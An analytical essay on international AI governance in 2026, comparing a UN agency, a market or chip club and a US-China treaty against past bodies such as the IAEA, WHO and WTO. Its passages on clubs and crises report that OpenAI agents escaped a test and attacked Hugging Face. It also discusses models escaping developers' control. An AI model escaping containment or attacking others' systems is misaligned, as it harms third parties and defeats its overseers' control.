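The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying to bring both powers into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI that can improve itself had come much closer in recent months, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

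One advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the text, and it has no permanent secretariat, so nobody would be responsible for checking whether governments kept their promises. The most demanding part of the plan is the independent checks, which could range from a company hiring its own auditor to foreign inspectors testing a model before release. The American position suggests that Washington would accept only the weaker versions.

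Burnham's plan had already run into these difficulties by 4 December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on a Politico article, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Britain could go ahead with one, much as other WTO members built an appeals system without the United States. But an AI compact without the United States or China would leave out the countries whose companies build most of the leading models. Its members could still set conditions for selling those models in their own markets.

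Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids passing a law that soon conflicts with an international standard, but it also means a government that stalls the negotiations could delay British regulation.

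### What can be learned so early

These bodies are all too new for anyone to judge their performance. The Global Dialogue has met once, and WAICO's founders signed its agreement less than five months ago. By contrast, Lall's ratings and Sommerer's counts of decisions relied on years of activity. The American refusal to join a body is also not obstruction in itself, since the other members can carry on without the United States.

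The record does show which arrangements each power will accept. The United States let the General Assembly create the Global Dialogue and itself proposed the incident channel, neither of which gives outsiders authority over American companies. China has accepted more, including the UN process and an organisation on its own territory, but nothing it has publicly agreed to would let outsiders check what its companies are doing. As Downs and colleagues warned, governments readily join agreements that require little of them, so WAICO's 29 signatures are weak evidence of what those states would accept from a stronger body.

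There is better evidence on a narrower point, that rivalry does not rule out cooperation. The United States proposed the channel only three months after Bessent had described China's progress as the biggest AI risk. But agreeing to send warnings is much easier than keeping the agreement. The first incident that one government would rather hide will be a better test of the arrangement than the announcements have been, provided the other government finds out about it.

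## Proposed AI agencies tested against the record

Most people who propose AI agencies want something much stronger than the warning channel between Washington and Beijing. Their proposals range from a UN agency open to every country to a treaty run by two governments. Nobody can observe how an agency performs before it exists, but governments have already tried most of the features they propose on ships, nuclear material, diseases and trade.

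### Proposals before 2025

In 2020 the researchers Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether governments should put AI under one central body or leave it to several. They thought a central body would have more political weight and would make it easier for poorer countries to take part, since following many forums is expensive. But they also thought it would be slow to set up and hard to change, and they warned that a badly designed one could be worse than several bodies.

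In 2023 Lewis Ho and co-authors described four kinds of institution to build scientific consensus, set standards, spread access to AI and carry out safety research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each had precedents among existing organisations. The same year, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country enforced minimum standards on its developers, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. This resembles the tanker rules, which importing countries could enforce at their ports.

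In 2024 a UN advisory body reported that only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. But Chesterman, who had been the body's principal researcher, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that governments at a UN summit that year did not want an ambitious new structure and had no money for one.

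Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad approaches to governing AI: stopping the technology from spreading, verifying that countries keep to agreed limits, and giving an international body a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that some steps would be worth taking under any of them.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the idea of an international AI agency had prominent supporters. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, recalls in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs, called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argued in *TIME* that governments have managed global risks before, from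 nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). A day earlier, a candidate for UN secretary-general had asked for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

These precedents are good evidence that rival governments can create an agency for a dangerous subject, but given the IAEA's record in Iraq and WHO's on Ebola, they are weaker evidence that the agency will work when it is needed.

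Other recent proposals rely on the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can limit the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a halt, possibly for decades, in work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task.

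### How AI differs from older subjects of regulation

An AI agency would have few companies to watch. Google and OpenAI build leading models, Nvidia and TSMC supply the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the computing, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). That should make inspection easier than it was for thousands of tankers. But two governments have authority over most of the leading developers, and AI has no equivalent of the foreign port that a tanker must enter to deliver its oil. A company can train and use a model without leaving its own country.

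Most of these developers are rich private companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, about 150 times the UN's regular budget. Chesterman points out that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. But governments still control the companies' markets, infrastructure and supplies. A company cannot easily keep out inspectors its own government has ordered it to admit, so an agency's main difficulty will probably be with governments.

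AI also changes faster than governments usually amend treaties. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would be about 1% of the original amount after four years. IAEA members voted in 1999 to enlarge the agency's Board, and the change has still not taken effect. An AI treaty with a fixed technical limit could be obsolete before enough countries had ratified it.

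Finally, nobody has settled how to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that treaty proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist in adequate form, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 18 experts, finds it unclear how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the many systems that can contain AI.

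Kozyulin's objection is persuasive against a ban on using AI for some purpose, since ordinary computers can run many models, but less so against a limit on training the largest models, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible but argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them.

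Physical inspection, however, exposes more secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to copy a model. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, also thinks verification currently does more political damage than either power can bear. Better technical tools could reduce that damage by proving compliance without revealing how a model works. Research on verification is therefore one of the few kinds of design work that might change what a great power will accept.

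### A universal agency that decides by consensus

A UN agency open to every country would answer the complaint that a few rich states write the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over new banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08, even though the crisis had hurt them. The agency could also collect evidence, share safety methods and help countries without AI companies of their own. The UN already has a scientific panel and an annual dialogue that could grow into such an agency.

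The agency would have much more trouble inspecting anyone. Before its staff could examine a data centre in the United States, its members would have to adopt a rule on inspections, which Washington could stop by objecting. Washington could then refuse to sign the separate agreement that opened its territory, as states can with the IAEA's Additional Protocol. If it signed, inspectors would still need it to make the company cooperate. China would have the same three chances to stop an inspection of a Chinese laboratory.

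Majority voting would remove only the first of these obstacles. It helped the World Food Programme run projects that the United States disliked, but those projects did not need American territory. Wilkinson and colleagues expect consensus to reduce any text to what the least willing member will accept. The IMO's carbon price stalled this way, and the agency would probably fail in the same way whenever a rule threatened an important AI company.

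If members paid dues on the UN's scale, the United States would owe 22% of the budget and China 20%. The other members would have to pay 28% more to cover a missing American share, and 72% more if both countries stayed out. They could probably afford this for a small agency, but they could not replace access to the leading developers.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China's influence within international organisations to grow as the United States rejects global governance, but thinks the organisations may lose influence. Leicht predicts that a Chinese-backed effort without equal American support would very likely fail, because other countries would fear losing American chips and models. The 29 founders of China's new AI organisation evidently thought the risk was worth taking, though they have not had to apply any rules to American companies.

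A bold leader might get more out of a weak mandate, as Brundtland did at WHO. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of the next UN secretary-general is critical, partly for this reason. But the United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so a candidate who openly planned to confront either would have little chance of getting the job.

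### A club that ties access to inspection

A smaller group of countries could offer something valuable only to those that accept inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls. A country that wanted the most advanced chips would have a reason to join and follow the rules.

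The United States could block this version without a vote, because it decides where American companies may sell their chips. It could also capture the system by using it to favour its allies or its own companies. If the United States joined and China did not, the club could deny China chips, but that would give China more reason to make its own, and the threat would weaken as Chinese chips improved. Koremenos and colleagues found that excluding a state does not help when that state is causing the problem, and a club without China would leave many of the leading developers uninspected.

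A club could instead control access to customers. European countries, Britain, Japan and others might refuse to let a company sell its models unless inspectors had examined how it trained them. Neither the United States nor China would have a vote, so neither could stop the club as the United States stopped the WTO's Appellate Body. Members could pay for the inspectors themselves or charge developers a fee, which would protect the budget from any one government.

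To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer earns 20 a year in the club's markets. If inspections would cost it 8 in fees, delays and exposed secrets, it would let the inspectors in. If its own government threatened a penalty of 15 for doing so, the total cost would rise to 23, and the developer would leave the club's markets instead.

A club that turned away the best AI developers would have to manage without their models and might fall behind its competitors. Countries that turned away a tanker, by contrast, could get their oil from another ship. The club would have a stronger position if several developers sold equally good models and at least one accepted inspection.

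The likely members' past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they would hold firm. Wilkinson and colleagues report that pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth have shifted the European Union's focus from safety towards competitiveness. They also find that few countries have copied its AI law.

The club would have to inspect training, because inspecting only the finished product would leave two gaps. A company could sell the club a safer version than it sold elsewhere, much as tanker owners might have fitted segregated tanks only to ships that served the American market. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late.

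A club of this kind would not bind countries that stayed out, which is also the main weakness of the WTO members' substitute for the Appellate Body, since it does not bind the United States. Another danger is that rival clubs could form, and a company could choose whichever had less demanding rules. According to Tsinghua CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, some people in American policy circles already see China's AI organisation as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains.

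### An agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would start with the two countries whose participation matters most. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks. Other countries could join the agreement, and a few powerful ones might join the council. The plan would work roughly as follows:

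1. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Officials then track new chips from the factory.
2. Owners move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
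3. The agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
4. Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the limits impossible to check. Inspectors interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.
5. Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if these fail they may disrupt the offender's project by other means.

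The limits on chips and on training fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s can do very roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they could reach 10²² operations in a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, then two years later the same chips could get the same result in about 80 days. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could do what once took 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and the research restrictions are the most intrusive part of their plan.

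The plan would avoid several failures of earlier agencies. Inspectors would look for undeclared sites from the start, which the IAEA did not do in Iraq. The two most important members would be rivals with large intelligence services, so each would have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating and the means to do it. The council could change the technical limits without waiting for national parliaments to approve the changes.

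However, either government could block a decision, withhold money from the technical body or leave. The same weakness emptied the Appellate Body, and it would be worse here because no other members could carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

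Other countries could also see the plan as capture by two states, which would decide what research the others may do and punish any that disobeyed. Stone's account of the IMF suggests that weaker members tolerate a leading state's control as long as they gain from membership. Scher and colleagues' plan would offer other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses. That might be enough for many of them, though perhaps not for one with a promising AI industry.

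Whether the two governments have reason to agree depends on what they think the winner of a race would get. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A government that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to do the same, since 10 is more than 8. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so good inspection could make a deal possible by giving each government enough confidence that the other will hold back.

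If winning alone were worth 12, each government would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and inspection would help only if violations were punished. Martin and Kelly's conclusion that restraint is rational is therefore most convincing to governments that doubt they could safely use what they won. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher supports such doubt by arguing that nuclear weapons gave their owners an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builders too.

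American and Chinese leaders do not seem to hold this view strongly enough to act on it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. Even modest limits would be hard to negotiate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to aim for some constraints on China and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China would probably object if only the American constraints were modest.

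The table compares the three designs.

| | Universal UN agency | Club | US–China agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can block it | Any member, under consensus | The United States, if it relies on chips; no outsider, if it relies on markets | Either government |
| Who pays | All members, with 42% from the two powers on the UN scale | Members, and possibly developers | Mainly the two governments |
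| What it can inspect | Whatever each state agrees to open | Whatever developers open in return for chips or customers | Chips, data centres, training runs and researchers |
| If the United States stays out | Useful forum, little access to leading developers | No chip club; a market club under American pressure | No agreement |
| If China stays out | No access to Chinese developers | Possible rival club | No agreement |
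| Failure it would avoid | Poor countries left out of new banking rules | Blockade by one member, as at the WTO | Undeclared sites, as in Iraq |
| Failure it would repeat | Deadlock, as over the IMO's carbon price | Rules that miss the main objector, as with the WTO substitute | Collapse when one party leaves |

Of the three proposals, only the US–China agreement could cover most of the leading developers, but it is the hardest to reach and the easiest for one government to end. The market club is the most practical if Washington refuses to take part, as long as its members are willing to lose access to some good models.

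### Whether expertise would protect an AI agency

Lall found that agencies with technically complex tasks tend to keep more freedom from member states, partly because government delegates struggle to write alternatives to the staff's proposals. AI is complex, but this protection depends on the agency having the expertise, and AI companies have most of it. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it gave the institute £100 million for two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say major laboratories spend more than that in a week. Most regulators cannot test leading models on their own computers, so they depend on what developers report or choose to show them.

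Complexity would also hinder some delegates more than others. American and Chinese officials can ask their own companies and institutes to check what the agency's staff tell them, while most other governments can't. Its expertise might therefore give an AI agency some freedom from its weaker members but much less from the two powers most able to obstruct it.

Lall argues that an agency can also protect itself by allying with outside partners that share its aims. AI companies have the money and influence to be strong allies, and they might support common standards that saved them from following dozens of national laws. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that these companies have commercial reasons to resist capability limits and costly checks. Chesterman observes that many companies accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal.

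Staff who depend on companies could also become cautious, as UNHCR's staff seem to have done when they depended on Bangladesh for access to refugee camps. An AI agency that could test a model only with the developer's permission might soften its findings to keep that access. Members could reduce this risk by giving inspectors a legal right to test models, enough computing power to do so, and salaries that compete with the industry's. They could also protect whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

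Another option is to rely on national experts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models, their security and their developers' management. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes already work with the developers, but they depend on their governments. Chesterman points out that Britain and the United States had both renamed theirs within about two years of the first AI safety summit in 2023. A government that disliked a pause could change its institute's instructions much more easily than an international agency's.

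A narrow mandate would make the shortage of expertise less serious. Chesterman thinks that the main gap in global rules is the lack of firm limits on AI that nobody could control or contain, and that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with many other harms. An agency that enforced a few such limits would need fewer specialists than one responsible for every effect of AI.

### Waiting for a crisis

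Some scholars doubt that any of these designs will get far until something goes badly wrong. Chesterman argues that major change in world institutions requires a crisis, citing the League of Nations after the First World War, the UN after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilkinson and colleagues argue, slightly more cautiously, that rapid progress on AI "may only become possible" when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing.

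The record gives this view considerable support. WHO's members finished revising their regulations after SARS, and the IAEA got its Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. But WTO members agreed to binding rulings without a comparable disaster, mainly because the United States and others expected to gain from them. American threats to impose national rules also helped produce the tanker treaty. A great power that wants an agreement can therefore sometimes bring one about, as a crisis would.

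Crises also fail to produce agencies, as Wilkinson and colleagues show with three cases. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it changed national policies much more than international ones. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry, yet Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it led to little or no durable international structure. That judgment is a bit harsh, since governments have amended WHO's regulations and adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but they have yet to finish the agreement's most important annex.

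Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if four conditions hold:

- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- It hurts all the major powers about equally.
- People trust the relevant experts.
- Institutions that can respond already exist.

Three cases cannot establish such a list, because they differed in many other ways. But the list does fit the response to the attack on Hugging Face. One American company's agents attacked another company's platform, and China suffered no comparable harm. Two months later, the United States proposed a warning channel but continued to reject a global agency.

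The fourth condition is the best argument for preparing now. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how American officials and others had a complete draft of a deal to cut the use of a group of greenhouse gases years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. They want governments to draft AI agreements in the same way, with a fixed core and separate parts that negotiators can match to whatever has happened. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in an emergency. These preparations would cost far less than a full agency and would not require the United States or China to accept limits in advance.

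Building the whole agency before a crisis carries more risk. If its founders could agree only on consensus decisions and voluntary inspection, they might be unable to remove those rules when a crisis came. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned of this danger in 2020. But leaving everything until the crisis is also risky, because frightened governments may hurry, and public attention may move on before they finish. Governments supported WHO's bold response to SARS, but about a year later they agreed to restrict its director-general's freedom.

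WHO's delay over Ebola suggests that the founders of an AI agency should settle early how its powers are triggered. WHO's director-general could declare an emergency but was reluctant to upset the affected governments. Under the banking rules, a bank that passes a set score automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. An AI agreement could similarly require inspections after certain kinds of incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so that nobody in the secretariat would have to decide whether to offend a great power. Governments might still refuse to let the inspectors in, but the refusal would be public and would break a promise they had already made.

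Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, thinks it is a mistake to wait for another warning shot and wants governments to act now. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards, but says it needs US and Chinese support. Krasodomski also co-wrote the Chatham House paper, so a person can evidently expect that a crisis will be necessary and still seek an agreement before it happens.

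The case for acting early depends on what kind of crisis people expect. Banks and governments survived the 2008 financial crisis and could write better rules afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling its use afterwards would take much more intrusive measures. If they are right that the worst outcome is human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from such a crisis. Smaller incidents would then be the only useful warnings, and so far they have led to a channel for reporting further incidents.
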